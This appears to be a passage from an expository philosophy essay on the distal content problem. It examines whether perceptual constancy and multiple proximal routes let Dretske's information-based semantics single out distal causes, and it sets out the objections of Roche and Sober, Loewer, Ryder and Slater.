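# Perceptual Constancy and Multiple Proximal Routes as a Solution to the Distal Content Problem

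## What is the distal content problem?

The distal content problem, or distality problem, is a problem in the philosophy of mind about what perceptual states represent. When someone sees a dog or hears a bell, a chain of causes runs from the object, through light or sound, to the sense organs and into the brain. Nearly everyone thinks the state at the end of that chain represents the dog or the bell. The problem is to explain why it does not represent something in between, such as the pattern of light on the retina. This especially troubles philosophers who hope to explain what a mental state is about by what causes it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace the problem back at least to David Armstrong in 1968 and Fred Dretske in 1981.

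In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske used the example of a doorbell. A visitor presses a button, which closes an electrical circuit, and the current makes a bell ring. The bell moves the air, which makes a listener's eardrum vibrate. The vibration passes through the small bones of the ear to the auditory nerve, and an internal state of the listener changes. The listener hears the bell. But the button and the eardrum belong to the same chain, and in a passage that the blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* reproduces, Dretske asked, "What makes the bell so special that we designate it as the thing heard?" The eardrum seems too near to be the answer, and the button too far away. Dretske treated the two ends of the chain separately, and most of the later argument has been about the near end.

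The distal cause is the condition in the outside world, here the ringing bell, at the far end of the causal chain that leads to the internal state. The proximal stimulus is the condition at the system's input surface, here the vibration of the eardrum. In vision, it is the pattern of light on the retina.

A representation is a state that is about something, and its content is what it represents to be the case. For example, the belief that today is sunny has the content that today is sunny. If today is grey, the belief still has that content, but the content is false, so the belief misrepresents the weather. Many philosophers think that a state that could never misrepresent would not be a representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

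The choice of link matters because it determines when the listener is mistaken. Suppose someone plays a good recording of a doorbell in the next room, and the listener's eardrum vibrates just as it would if the bell had rung. The listener is mistaken if their state represents that the bell is ringing, but not if it represents only that the eardrum is vibrating in a certain way. If it represents only the vibration, hardly any trick short of tampering with the nerve could produce an error.

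Behaviour gives a reason to favour the distal cause. A person who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would be odd if the visual state represented reflected light or retinal firing. This is good evidence that the state represents the chair, but it does not explain how the state came to have that content, which is the question philosophers in this debate are trying to answer.

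They must also build content out of materials that involve no meaning, such as causes, probabilities and the history of a species. They can't reply that the listener *takes* the sound to come from a bell, because taking something to be so is already a mental state with content, and the reply would assume what it should explain. Nor can they appeal to a designer, because a designer's intentions also have content. A pressure gauge, as Cohen points out in *Information and Content*, represents pressure because its makers intended it to.

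### The crude causal theory

The simplest attempt is the crude causal theory, named by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1987. In Garson's version, from *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, the content of a type of representation is whatever reliably causes representations of that type. For example, cows reliably cause a certain type of state in people who look at them, so a state of that type means that there is a cow. Nobody holds this version of the theory, but it is useful for showing the difficulty in its simplest form.

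The ringing bell reliably causes the listener's internal state, but so do the movement of the air and the vibration of the eardrum. The eardrum's vibration is, if anything, a more reliable cause than the bell, since fewer things can go wrong between it and the state. If the wiring works, pressing the button is a reliable cause too. All of these causes pass the theory's only test, so its defender must either accept that the state means all of them at once or find a further condition that only the bell meets.

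Counting only what causes the state under normal conditions (good light, a sensible distance, a sober observer) is a natural proposal, but it excludes only some unwanted causes, such as a dose of LSD that might produce a dog-state when no dog is present. Intermediate causes remain because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a dog produces the state by way of a retinal image even under normal conditions.

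### Information with a probability of 1

Dretske did not start from causes as such. He started from information, a notion he adapted from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this definition: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is some object or source, F is a condition it may be in, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol is 1 given the reading and would have been lower without it. Knowledge has content, so a theory meant to explain content could not keep k. The later version requires only that the probability be 1 given the signal and certain background conditions.

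Dretske held those background conditions fixed and calculated probabilities only over what can vary while they stay in place. If possibilities such as a weakened voltmeter spring or a prankster interfering with the leads counted, no instrument would ever carry any information. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if the two are equally warm, because a change next door would not move the mercury.

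Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than a more easily reached threshold such as 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and that s is G (also 0.91) but not that s is both, since the joint probability might be as low as 0.82. Second, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and nothing obvious changes with 95 or 99 red balls out of 100. Third, and directly relevant to the doorbell, Dretske accepted the xerox principle, on which C carries the information that A if C carries the information that B and B carries the information that A. A threshold of 0.9 would violate this principle, because two links of 0.91 each can give an end-to-end probability below 0.9, and the information would then be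 lost even though each link carried it.

The xerox principle lets information travel down a chain, which creates the old difficulty again. Dretske himself noted that if the sound at the ear carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. The listener's state also carries both, along with information about the air and the eardrum.

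Dretske had a rule for choosing which of the many pieces of information in a signal is its content. In Cohen's summary, the content is the piece that is not nested in any other, where one piece is nested in another if the second carries the first. The rule excludes the pressing of the button, which is nested in the ringing of the bell. But the ringing is nested in the vibration of the eardrum, so the rule on its own excludes the ringing too and moves the content inward.

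Roche and Sober proved a general result of this kind. B stands for the listener's state occurring, X for the bell ringing and P for the eardrum vibrating. They assume that earlier events in the chain raise the probability of later ones. They also assume that P screens off X from B, which means that once we know whether the eardrum vibrated, learning whether the bell rang doesn't change the probability of the state. On these assumptions, Pr(X | B) can be 1 only if Pr(P | B) is also 1.

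Suppose the state guaranteed that the bell was ringing but not that the eardrum was vibrating. Then the state would sometimes occur while the eardrum was still, and the bell would be certain to be ringing on those occasions too. But the vibration screens off the bell from the state, so when the eardrum is still, the state makes no difference to the probability that the bell is ringing. The bell would therefore have to be certain to ring whenever the eardrum was still, which contradicts the assumption that ringing makes vibration more likely. So anyone who identifies content with whatever has a probability of 1 given the state must include the eardrum's vibration if they include the bell's ringing. The proof assumes that the bell can influence the state only through the eardrum's vibration.

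### Which object, and which property of it

The distality problem is easily confused with a different dispute that uses many of the same examples. When a toad snaps at a worm, certain cells in its midbrain become active. Some philosophers hold that this activity means *there is a worm*, others that it means *there is something to eat*. Karen Neander held that it means *there is a small elongated thing moving in the direction of its longest axis*. They all agree that the toad's state is about the thing in front of it, but they disagree about which property the state represents that thing as having. Garson, following an established usage, calls this dispute the vertical problem and the distality problem the horizontal one.

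The vertical dispute has consequences for error too. A frog that darts its tongue at a small dark pellet has made a mistake if its state means *food*, but not if its state means *small, dark and moving*. A philosopher could leave that question open and still ask why the state is about the pellet rather than the dark spot the pellet casts on the frog's retina, which is a different thing in a different place.

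Roche and Sober also distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem. A fox seen from far away may cause the state that dogs usually cause. On the crude causal theory, the state then means *dog or distant fox*, so the apparent error isn't one. The rival contents in the disjunction problem describe what is in the environment at the same time, whereas those in the distality problem are successive events along the causal chain. A theory that correctly decides between *dog* and *dog or distant fox* may therefore still imply that the state represents an event on the retina.

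### Constancy and function

Perceptual constancy occurs when an object's property and the perceptual state both stay the same even though the proximal stimulus changes. A sheet of white paper looks white both in bright daylight and in a dim room, though far less light reaches the eye from it indoors. Suppose the paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it, a lump of charcoal reflects 5 per cent, and daylight is a hundred times stronger than the lamp indoors. The charcoal in daylight then sends the eye about six times as much light as the paper does indoors, yet the charcoal looks black and the paper white. Something in the visual system must be compensating for the lighting, for instance by comparing a surface with those around it. A process that produces constancy in this way is a constancy mechanism.

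A sheet of paper can cause the same internal state in bright light and in dim light, but by different routes. A route is one causal path from the distal cause, through a particular proximal stimulus, to the internal state. Both of these routes run through one channel, the eye. A person who can recognise a doorbell either by its sound or by the sight of its moving hammer has two channels, with many routes through each.

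Several theories that use constancy also use biological function. Most of these philosophers hold that a trait has a function when earlier traits of the same type did something that helped their bearers survive and reproduce, and natural selection preserved the type for that reason. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Similarly, a perceptual state could have the function of carrying a certain piece of information and sometimes fail to carry it.

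Dretske needed something like this because content can be false and information, as he defined it, cannot. But function alone does not pick out the bell. Garson observes that a perceptual mechanism selected for responding to worms was also selected for responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, because it responded to worms by responding to those patterns.

In the chapter *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) remarked in passing that constancy mechanisms help determine what people see, hear and smell. This idea grew into the proposal that a perceptual state represents its distal cause, not the nearer links in the causal chain, because many different proximal stimuli lead to the same state and the distal cause is what they have in common.

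## How does perceptual constancy count in favour of distal content?

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske dealt with the far end of the doorbell's causal chain, the button, before the near end. He wanted an information-based reason to say that the listener hears only the bell, even though the listener's experience carries information about both the bell and the button.

### Cutting the wire between button and bell

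Suppose someone short-circuits the doorbell so that it sometimes rings with nobody at the door. The listener's experience still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries any information about the button, because the bell now rings whether or not anyone presses the button. The information about the button always depended on the link between button and bell, and the information about the bell did not. Dretske said that the experience gives the bell *primary representation* and the button *secondary representation*. People hear what their experience gives primary representation.

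*Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* reproduces the pages of the book that give the general definition. A state S gives primary representation to a property B, and secondary representation to a property P, if S's information about P depends on the informational relation between B and P but S's information about B does not. This definition allows for hearing a button. Dretske imagined a rusty one that squeaks loudly when someone presses it. The listener gets information about the button from the squeak even if the wire to the bell is dead, so the button has primary representation, and we would say that the listener hears it.

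The test also gives a sensible result for instruments. If someone cuts the wire between a car's petrol tank and its fuel gauge, the driver's visual experience still carries information about the needle but none about the petrol. The test therefore implies that the driver sees the needle, not the petrol. Dretske said the same about fuel gauges in his précis.

However, the same test gives the wrong answer at the near end of the chain, where it compares the bell and the eardrum rather than the button and the bell. If a muscle spasm in the ear sometimes makes the eardrum vibrate when no bell is ringing, the listener's state still carries information about the eardrum but no longer about the bell. The test then implies that the eardrum has primary representation and the bell only secondary, so people hear their own eardrums. Dretske raised this difficulty himself. The test will always favour the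 nearer of two neighbouring links, because the state's information about the farther link comes through the nearer one. It would also favour the auditory nerve over the eardrum.

### Four retinal patterns and one ball

The nearer link can displace the bell only if the state carries information about it, and Dretske's answer was that in perception it generally doesn't. His evidence was the constancy of size, shape and colour. He wrote the argument as a short passage of prose. Its premises and conclusions are these:

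1. A perceptual state represents only conditions about which it carries information.
2. A state R carries the information that a condition obtains only if the probability of that condition, given R and the background conditions, is 1.
3. When perceptual constancy holds, an object with the property F produces R on different occasions by way of different proximal stimuli: s1, s2, s3 and so on.
4. So, for each of these stimuli, the probability that it is present, given R, is less than 1.
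5. So R does not carry the information that s1 is present, or that s2 is, and it represents neither. The same goes for the rest.
6. Under normal viewing conditions, R occurs only when an object with F is present, so the probability of such an object, given R, is 1.
7. So R carries the information that an object with F is present, and among these candidates that is the only thing it can represent.

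A tennis ball will serve as an example. It is 6.7 centimetres across, and at distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres it takes up about 4 degrees, 2 degrees, 1 degree and half a degree of the visual field. Call the four retinal patterns s1 to s4. Suppose that on 100 occasions a ball appears 20 times, five times at each distance, that every one of the patterns leads to R, and that R never occurs otherwise. Then

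Pr(ball | R) = 20/20 = 1

Pr(s1 | R) = 5/20 = 1/4

and the figure for each of the other patterns is also 1/4. Before R occurs, the probability of a ball is only 20/100, so R meets both halves of Dretske's definition of carrying information. It carries the information that a ball is present and leaves it open which of the four patterns is on the retina.

Each pattern is enough to produce R, so Pr(R | s1) is 1, but R does not guarantee that s1 is present. The argument rests on this asymmetry, which also changes what Dretske's rule about nested information picks out. The presence of the ball is nested in s1, since s1 carries the information that there is a ball. But R does not carry the information that s1 is present, so s1 is no longer a candidate for R's content.

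R can do this because it has lost information. Another passage of the book, in *Sensation and Perception*, illustrates this with a speedometer that registers 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and controls four tones that tell a novice driver which gear to use. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, so when the car is going at 43, the probability of that speed given the tone is only 1/25. Dretske thought that a system recognises nothing until it discards information in this way. A computer program that labels a printed letter A only when it exactly matches a stored template has only relabelled the input. To recognise the letter, it would have to give the same label to an A in many typefaces, sizes and orientations.

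Constancy can give a reason to say that a state of the visual system represents something in the outside world only at a stage of processing where the activity stays the same across s1, s2, s3 and s4. The discharge of a photoreceptor, as Dretske noted, carries the information that a photon has arrived, and the firing of a cluster of ganglion cells, further on in the retina, carries the information that there is a sharp change in the light. Both vary with the proximal stimulus, so constancy gives no reason to say that either represents balls.

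### What the numbers take for granted

The argument works only if the proximal stimuli vary. If a creature only ever saw tennis balls from 2 metres away, Pr(s2 | R) would be 1, and R would carry the information that s2 was present as surely as the information that a ball was. Balthazar makes this point in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, against a later theory of Peter Schulte's that explains content by natural selection. He imagines animals whose visual system could cope with changes of lighting but whose ancestors lived under lighting that never changed. While the system was being selected, a certain surface colour always produced the same pattern of light at the eye. In this case, the unused capacity for constancy gives no reason to think that the system represents the surface rather than the light. Balthazar calls this a minor objection, and it probably is one for animals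 that move about. But it shows that the argument depends on what has happened to a creature, or could ordinarily happen to it, as well as on how its eyes and brain work.

A related difficulty comes from the background conditions that Dretske held fixed. If the distance of the ball were among them, then on an occasion when the ball was 2 metres away, the probability of s2, given R and the background conditions, would be 1, and premise 4 would fail. Dretske can reply that background conditions are supposed to be stable, whereas the distance of balls changes all the time. Yet he admitted that deciding what is stable enough to count is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. This hardly matters for the tennis ball, but for a factory camera bolted over a conveyor belt, it would be much less clear whether distance and lighting were background conditions, and the content of the camera's states would depend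 on the answer.

Premise 6 also needs defending. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, describes the traditional view of constancy as a capacity to recover the properties of distal objects from a largely ambiguous proximal stimulus. A ball twice as wide as a tennis ball and twice as far away also takes up 2 degrees of the visual field. If the visual system could use only the size of the retinal image, R would sometimes occur when the ball was the wrong size, and the probability in premise 6 would fall below 1.

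Dretske knew that the stimulus at the eye is often equivocal on its own, but he replied that the visual system uses other information too. To register which way up an object is, for example, the system combines the retinal image with signals about the tilt of the body, the position of the head and the movement of the eyes. It also uses changes in the image over time. So s1 to s4 should stand for everything the system uses on each occasion, including any cues to distance. These combined inputs also differ from one another, so premise 4 still holds.

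Even so, a probability of exactly 1 is a demanding requirement. Suppose that on one further occasion a knock on the head produces R with no ball in sight. Now Pr(ball | R) is 20/21, or about 0.95, and Pr(s1 | R) is about 0.24. By Dretske's definition, R no longer carries the information that a ball is present. Premise 5 is unaffected, but the positive half of the argument fails. The philosopher of science Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, though one that Dretske's general plan could survive. If the threshold were lowered to 0.9, R would again carry the information that a ball is present. But R could then carry information about a proximal stimulus as well. For example, if the ball were 2 metres away 97 times out of 100, Pr(s2 | R) would be close to 0.97, which is above the lower threshold.

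Dretske preferred to keep the threshold at 1 and restrict the cases that count. He assigned a probability of 0 to some possibilities, such as hallucinating a whole football game, when working out what information a normal person's senses can deliver. He also proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, when someone takes care that the right information is coming in. Later occurrences of the state can then be false. Cohen objects that for most signals there is no principled line between learning and what follows, and that the proposal does not explain how an unlearned state could misrepresent anything. The second objection matters here because the proposal would not cover any constancies that an animal has from birth.

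A last assumption concerns what R is. A tennis ball at 8 metres looks the same size as one at 2 metres, but it also looks farther away. Dretske compared sensory experience to a photograph, rich in detail that the perceiver never uses. If the whole experience specifies both the ball's size and its distance, the visual angle follows by simple geometry, and the experience carries information about the size of the retinal image after all. The argument works better if R is only the part of the experience that encodes size, since that part can stay the same while the part that encodes distance changes.

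### Learning that Elmer died

Later in the book, Dretske gave a second argument, about belief. Someone who believes that Elmer died may have read it in the newspaper, heard it from a friend or seen him die. The belief alone does not show which. "Our belief states do not themselves testify to their causal origin," Dretske wrote, in a passage that *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* also quotes. He described such a structure as mute about how its information arrived. If people with this belief were equally likely to have acquired it in each of these three ways, the probability that someone who had it got it from the newspaper would be 1/3.

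Dretske contrasted beliefs with the pointer of a voltmeter. A difference in voltage drives a current through the instrument, the current induces a magnetic field, and the field exerts a torque on the armature, which turns the pointer. The instrument is built so that information about the voltage can reach the pointer only by this route. When the pointer moves to 5 volts, its position therefore carries information about the current, the field and the torque as well as the voltage, and Dretske gave this as the reason voltmeters "do not believe anything."

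Dretske held that having several routes was necessary for a state to be a belief about something remote, but that other conditions had to hold too. An engineer could build a meter with a second mechanism that moved the same pointer without any current flowing. The reading would then carry no information about the current, but the meter would hardly have acquired beliefs. Similarly, the speedometer with four tones discards information about the exact speed, yet Dretske denied that it sees or knows anything. One difference he stressed is that the speedometer cannot learn, while a child can. A child learns what a bird is by seeing birds of many colours, in many postures, and coming to respond to them all in the same way.

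The two arguments have the same form but concern different kinds of variation. With constancy, the variation is within one sense. The same eye receives different patterns, and part of the resulting experience stays the same. In the case of Elmer, the source of the belief varies, and the sources may involve different senses or another person's word. Some of the varying links in the causal chain, such as a newspaper, are in the outside world and so are not proximal stimuli, but the second argument still excludes them from the content of the belief.

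For this reason, an experience and the belief it leads to can be about different links in the same causal chain. The driver sees the needle of the fuel gauge and comes to believe that the tank is almost empty. Because of constancy, the experience is not about one particular retinal image of the needle, and the cut-wire test rules out its being about the petrol. But the driver could have formed the same belief from the engine's spluttering or a passenger's warning, so the belief is not about the needle.

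The second argument also avoids the trouble over the richness of experience. Dretske held that the belief that something is an apple leaves out its colour, its size and the orange next to it, all of which the experience includes. No one could work out from the belief alone how the apple looked, or from what angle. But beliefs can be less reliable than perceptual states. Gullible people believe many falsehoods, so the probability that Elmer died, given that they believe it, may be well below 1. Dretske therefore needed the learning period, or something like it, more for beliefs than for vision.

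### Which causes remain

Dretske's 1981 argument establishes a narrower conclusion than the one he stated. He said that experience carries information about more distant things and not about "the behavior of our receptors or neural pathways". If the probabilities are as he supposed, a state that several proximal stimuli can produce does not represent any particular one of them, such as the 2-degree image of the ball or one exact vibration of the eardrum. By the same reasoning, it does not represent a particular pattern of light in the air, or the activity of any nerve cells that respond differently to the different patterns.

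Perceptual constancy does not exclude a cause that all the routes share. Suppose the routes from s1 to s4 meet in a group of brain cells whose firing then produces R. If those cells fire every time R occurs, the probability of their firing, given R, is 1, and the test of the cut link favours them over the ball. Dretske could reply that the firing of these cells is the representation and R is only its effect. He could not give this reply if the shared cause were some more abstract feature common to the patterns at the retina.

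Another possibility is that the state represents the proximal stimuli taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal theories raises the question of why a dog-state should mean *dog* and not some complex function of all the intermediaries between dogs and the state. The simplest such function is the proximal disjunction, the condition that one or another of the stimuli is present. Dretske's speedometer shows that this is a serious candidate. The third tone carries the information that the speed is somewhere from 25 to 49 (in whole numbers, 25 or 26 or 27, and so on up to 49), but not that it is 43.

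R likewise occurs only when s1, s2, s3 or s4 is on the retina. In the original example, one of these patterns is present on all 20 occasions when R occurs, so the probability of the disjunction given R is 20/20, the same as the ball's. Roche and Sober's proof also applies to the disjunction. It covers a nearer event only if the distal cause influences the state only through that event. No single pattern meets this condition, since the ball can produce R through the other three, but the disjunction of all four does.

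## Can a list of proximal causes take the place of the distal cause?

Dretske's 1981 argument excludes each particular proximal stimulus from the content of a perceptual state, but it does not exclude the disjunction of those stimuli, which remains a rival to the distal cause.

Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat, a small desert rodent that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Let R be the brain state that makes it leap away, s1 the pattern on its retina when it sees a snake, and s2 the vibration of its eardrum when it hears a rattle. A full list would be much longer, because snakes look and sound different on different occasions. Suppose R occurs 20 times, always because of s1 or s2, and a snake is there every time. Given R, the snake and the disjunction "s1 or s2" both have a probability of 1, as the tennis ball and its list of retinal patterns did.

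The link between the state and the disjunction is at least as reliable as the link between the state and the distal object, and it is more reliable once misrepresentation is possible. Suppose that dry seed pods rattle in the wind and produce R in the rat on five further occasions. Pr(snake | R) falls to 20/25, or 0.8, while Pr(s1 or s2 | R) is 25/25. The philosopher Dan Ryder made this point in a comment under the blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*

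If R meant only that s1 or s2 was present, the rat's mistake would disappear, as the listener's mistake about the recorded doorbell did.

### Jade and the ban on disjunctions

A defender of distal content could forbid disjunctive contents, so that a single condition is always chosen over a list. Ryder's counterexample is jade, a name shared by two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition and crystal structure. Someone who thinks that a bracelet is jade is right if it is made of either, so the content of the concept seems to be *jadeite or nephrite*, which the ban would rule out. Ryder thought colour concepts were a more radical case, presumably because surfaces that look the same shade of green can reflect light in physically very different ways.

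He also denied that there is a single objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive conditions. The difference would have to lie in the conditions themselves rather than in grammar, since *rattlesnake* is equivalent to *young rattlesnake or adult rattlesnake*, and anyone can coin a single word for *s1 or s2*. Rattlesnakes share an ancestry, an anatomy and a kind of venom, whereas a retinal pattern and a vibration of the eardrum have almost nothing in common except that snakes cause them and they cause R. But jadeite and nephrite don't have much in common either, beyond the toughness and appearance that led people to class them together. If a lack of unity doesn't disqualify *jadeite or nephrite*, the defender of the ban has to explain why it disqualifies *s1 or s2*.

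The blog post raises the possibility that parsimony might settle the matter, since the distal object is the only thing all the stimuli on the list have in common. Parsimony helps us choose between hypotheses that disagree about an unknown fact. But the two sides here can agree on every fact about the rat's eyes, ears and brain and about the local snakes, so it is hard to see what the simpler description would be more likely to get right. Peter Schulte later added an explicit condition to his own theory that favors less disjunctive causes, and Garson calls this condition ad hoc. Dretske instead looked for animals in which the list itself would change.

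### The bacterium with one magnet

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske asked how a physical system could get something wrong when nobody was there to interpret it. He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake." Slater quotes the paper at length in *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990).

He began with natural meaning, which belongs to reliable signs and, like information, cannot be false. A ringing doorbell naturally means that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells. If nobody is at the door, that particular ring does not naturally mean that somebody is.

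Functional meaning can be false. A fuel gauge has the job of indicating the state of the tank, and it does this partly by pointing to full when the tank is full. When the needle points to full, it therefore has the functional meaning that the tank is full. If the needle sticks there while the tank empties, it still has that functional meaning but no longer has the natural meaning that the tank is full, so the gauge misrepresents the tank.

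People give gauges their jobs, but Dretske turned to natural selection and some marine bacteria for an example of a job that nobody assigned. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim along them towards magnetic north reach sediment with little oxygen and avoid the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which would kill them. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets the other way round. A bar magnet held in the right place can make northern bacteria swim up to the surface, where they die.

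Whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on what its magnetosome has the function of indicating. The bar magnet has caused an error if that function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, the way down, or the direction of the earth's field. But if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, there has been no error, because the magnetosome lined up with that field perfectly, even though the field no longer led away from oxygen.

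The history of selection seems to favour the view that the magnetosome has the function of indicating where oxygen is. Slater points out that there is no reason to think the mechanism would have evolved if the local magnetic field had been unrelated to the location of oxygen. Dretske had already replied to this sort of argument with the example of a light-sensitive cell in a fruit fly. The cell helps the fly reach humid places, because dark places tend to be humid. It can do this just by indicating how dark a place is, and nothing in the fly need have the function of indicating humidity. Similarly, a magnetosome can help a bacterium avoid oxygen by indicating the direction of the local field.

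Dretske found the local field the more modest answer and thought talk of oxygen sounded a bit far-fetched, but he did not insist that the local field was right. He concluded that an organism this simple has no unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation. A kangaroo rat that could detect snakes only by one exact vibration of its eardrum would be in the same position.

### A second route, and then a third

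Dretske's next organism has two ways of detecting F, either through two senses, like the rat with its eyes and ears, or through two different signs within one sense. He used it to restate his 1981 argument in terms of function. If the function of the whole arrangement is to let the organism detect F, R can indicate F without indicating s1 and without indicating s2.

Dretske saw that adding a second route was not enough, because R might still have the function of indicating *s1 or s2*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a bacterium that has a light sensor as well as its magnet, and so has two routes to oxygen-free water. Its internal state could still have the function of indicating *local magnetic north or reduced light*, in which case the bar magnet would not cause an error.

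So Dretske added learning, specifically classical conditioning, in which a stimulus that at first has no effect comes to produce a response because it has repeatedly accompanied a stimulus that does. Suppose rattlesnakes have a scent, s3, that at first produces no response in a young kangaroo rat. After the rat has repeatedly smelled it while seeing a snake or hearing a rattle, the scent alone produces R. Later the rat may learn to respond to the scrape of scales on gravel, s4, and to other stimuli for as long as it goes on learning.

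At each stage of the rat's life, a finite list of stimuli can produce R, and Dretske accepted that R naturally means that something on the current list is present. But the list grows as the rat learns. If R has the same function throughout the rat's life, that function can't be to indicate *s1 or s2*, because that list became incomplete when the rat learned the scent. The list *s1 or s2 or s3* later became incomplete too. Each new stimulus was added because it was a sign of a rattlesnake, so R's function has always been to indicate rattlesnakes. R is therefore false when the rattling seed pods produce it, and the rat is mistaken.

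Dretske's conclusion about what R's function must be is conditional on the rat's cognitive mechanism having a "time-invariant function at all" (the passage is quoted under *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*). He thought that the mechanism must have one because it keeps serving the same need, here avoiding snakes, and serves it better as the rat learns.

### Loewer and the closed list

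Loewer (1987) pointed out in *From Information to Intentionality* that conditioning ends at death. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, he argued that a dead animal can acquire no new routes, so the list of proximal stimuli that its state came to indicate is then complete. If our kangaroo rat dies having learned seven signs of rattlesnakes, R's function may have been to indicate the disjunction of those seven.

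It would be strange if the content of R on the rat's third day depended on a scent it would first smell a year later. Theories of function usually appeal to past events, so Dretske could deny that the end of the rat's life settles what R meant at the beginning. But the difficulty remains, because the list of stimuli the rat has learned *so far* is closed on every day of its life, not only at its death.

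Loewer suggested that Dretske could appeal to all the routes the animal could acquire, not only those it did acquire. He was unsure whether this reply would succeed, and there are reasons to doubt it. A psychologist could train a kangaroo rat to respond to a musical note by playing the note whenever a snake appeared. Nearly any stimulus a rat can sense could become a trigger for R in this way, so the possibility of conditioning alone does not favour snakes over anything else. Dretske could count only stimuli that could become natural signs of rattlesnakes in the rat's desert. That list is more sensible, but it is also fixed for the rat's whole life, so an opponent can propose the disjunction of its members as the content. Dretske could answer that nobody can say what belongs on the list without mentioning rattlesnakes. But no shared mineral explains why people call both jadeite and nephrite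 jade, and a disjunctive content seemed acceptable in that case.

### Ryder and the longest list

In the same discussion under the blog post, Ryder denied that the rat's continuing need implies a constant informational function. The need implies only that something continues to serve it, and there are several ways to do so. A rat could avoid snakes in its youth using a state that meant *s1 or s2*, and later in life using one that meant *s1 or s2 or s3*.

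He also did not see why content should stay the same while an animal learns. People often refine their concepts, as when someone with a muddled concept that covers both mass and weight learns to separate them, and it is natural to say that the content of the concept has changed. This doesn't show that the content of R changes when the rat learns the scent. The rat's learning might be like a birdwatcher's learning to recognise a wren by its song, which leaves the concept of a wren much as it was. But Dretske needed a reason to treat the rat like the birdwatcher, and he could not assume that R is about snakes, since he was trying to establish that.

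Ryder's most direct objection is that one disjunction does stay constant, namely the longest. Suppose again that R occurs 20 times before the rat learns the scent, always by sight or sound. After it has learned, R occurs another 20 times, nine times by sight, six by sound and five by scent alone. A snake is present on all 40 occasions. The probabilities, given R, are these:

| Condition | Before learning | After learning |
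|---|---|---|
| A rattlesnake is present | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| s1 or s2 | 20/20 | 15/20 |
| s1 or s2 or s3 | 20/20 | 20/20 |

Whenever *s1 or s2* is true, *s1 or s2 or s3* is also true. The longer disjunction therefore has a probability of 1 in both periods, as the snake does, so learning has eliminated only the shorter one.

Dretske has a fairly good answer. Before the rat learned, R also carried the information that *s1 or s2 or the moon is full*, because adding an alternative to a true disjunction never makes it false. But nobody would say that R had the function of indicating that. A function has to reflect what helped the animal, and in the early period the scent helped no more than the moon did. So R has carried the information in the longest list all along, but it hasn't always had the function of indicating it. However, this answer makes the argument depend on function rather than information,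 and it doesn't answer Ryder's suggestion that the function itself changes.

The blog's author tried to avoid the longest list by observing that old triggers can also drop out. If the rat moved to a place where harmless insects rattled, it might stop responding to the sound. Then even the longest list would not match what produces R at every stage. Ryder asked how Dretske would distinguish this from ordinary refinement, in which a representation loses sensitivities that used to lead to mistakes. Anyone who already knows that R is about snakes can tell a sign that has stopped indicating snakes from one that never did, but R's history of triggers looks the same in both cases.

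### Slater on "time-invariant"

According to Slater, Dretske had to show both that an animal able to learn has no time-invariant proximal meaning and that a meaning which isn't time-invariant can't be a function. Slater argued that no single sense of "time-invariant" would let Dretske show both.

Suppose a meaning is time-invariant only if it *could not* change. The proximal meaning of R is then not time-invariant in any animal that can learn, as Dretske wanted. But consider a kangaroo rat that spends its life in a small enclosure where only the sound of the rattle ever triggers R. The rat could have learned to respond to the scent, but it never had the chance. For this rat, R has always been a sign of s2, and Slater saw no reason why R could not have the function of indicating s2. Dretske let the natural meaning of a doorbell depend on what actually happens in the neighbourhood, whatever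 squirrels might have done, so he could hardly ignore what actually happened to the rat.

Suppose instead that a meaning fails to be time-invariant only if it actually changes. It is then more plausible that such a meaning cannot be a function, but the ability to learn no longer guarantees that a meaning changes. The enclosed rat can learn, yet its proximal meaning stays constant.

Slater's other objection concerns the distal side, where Dretske said that R continues to indicate rattlesnakes while the rat learns because, by hypothesis, any new stimulus to which R becomes conditioned is a natural sign of a rattlesnake. An animal that satisfied this hypothesis would never learn a false sign. Slater called it the Perfect Learner and doubted that any existed. Real animals develop aversions to harmless foods with unfamiliar tastes. They attack a provocative-looking object that happens to appear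 after something has hurt them, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone.

Slater also cited an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, which suggests that conditioning doesn't track the relation Dretske needed. Two groups of rats heard a tone that always came with an electric shock, so the probability of a shock given the tone was 1 for both. One group also received shocks without the tone. Rescorla measured learning by whether the tone interrupted the rats' bar-pressing, and in this group it did not, although these rats received more shocks altogether. If kangaroo rats are similar, one that met many snakes without smelling anything might never learn the scent, even if only rattlesnakes gave it off.

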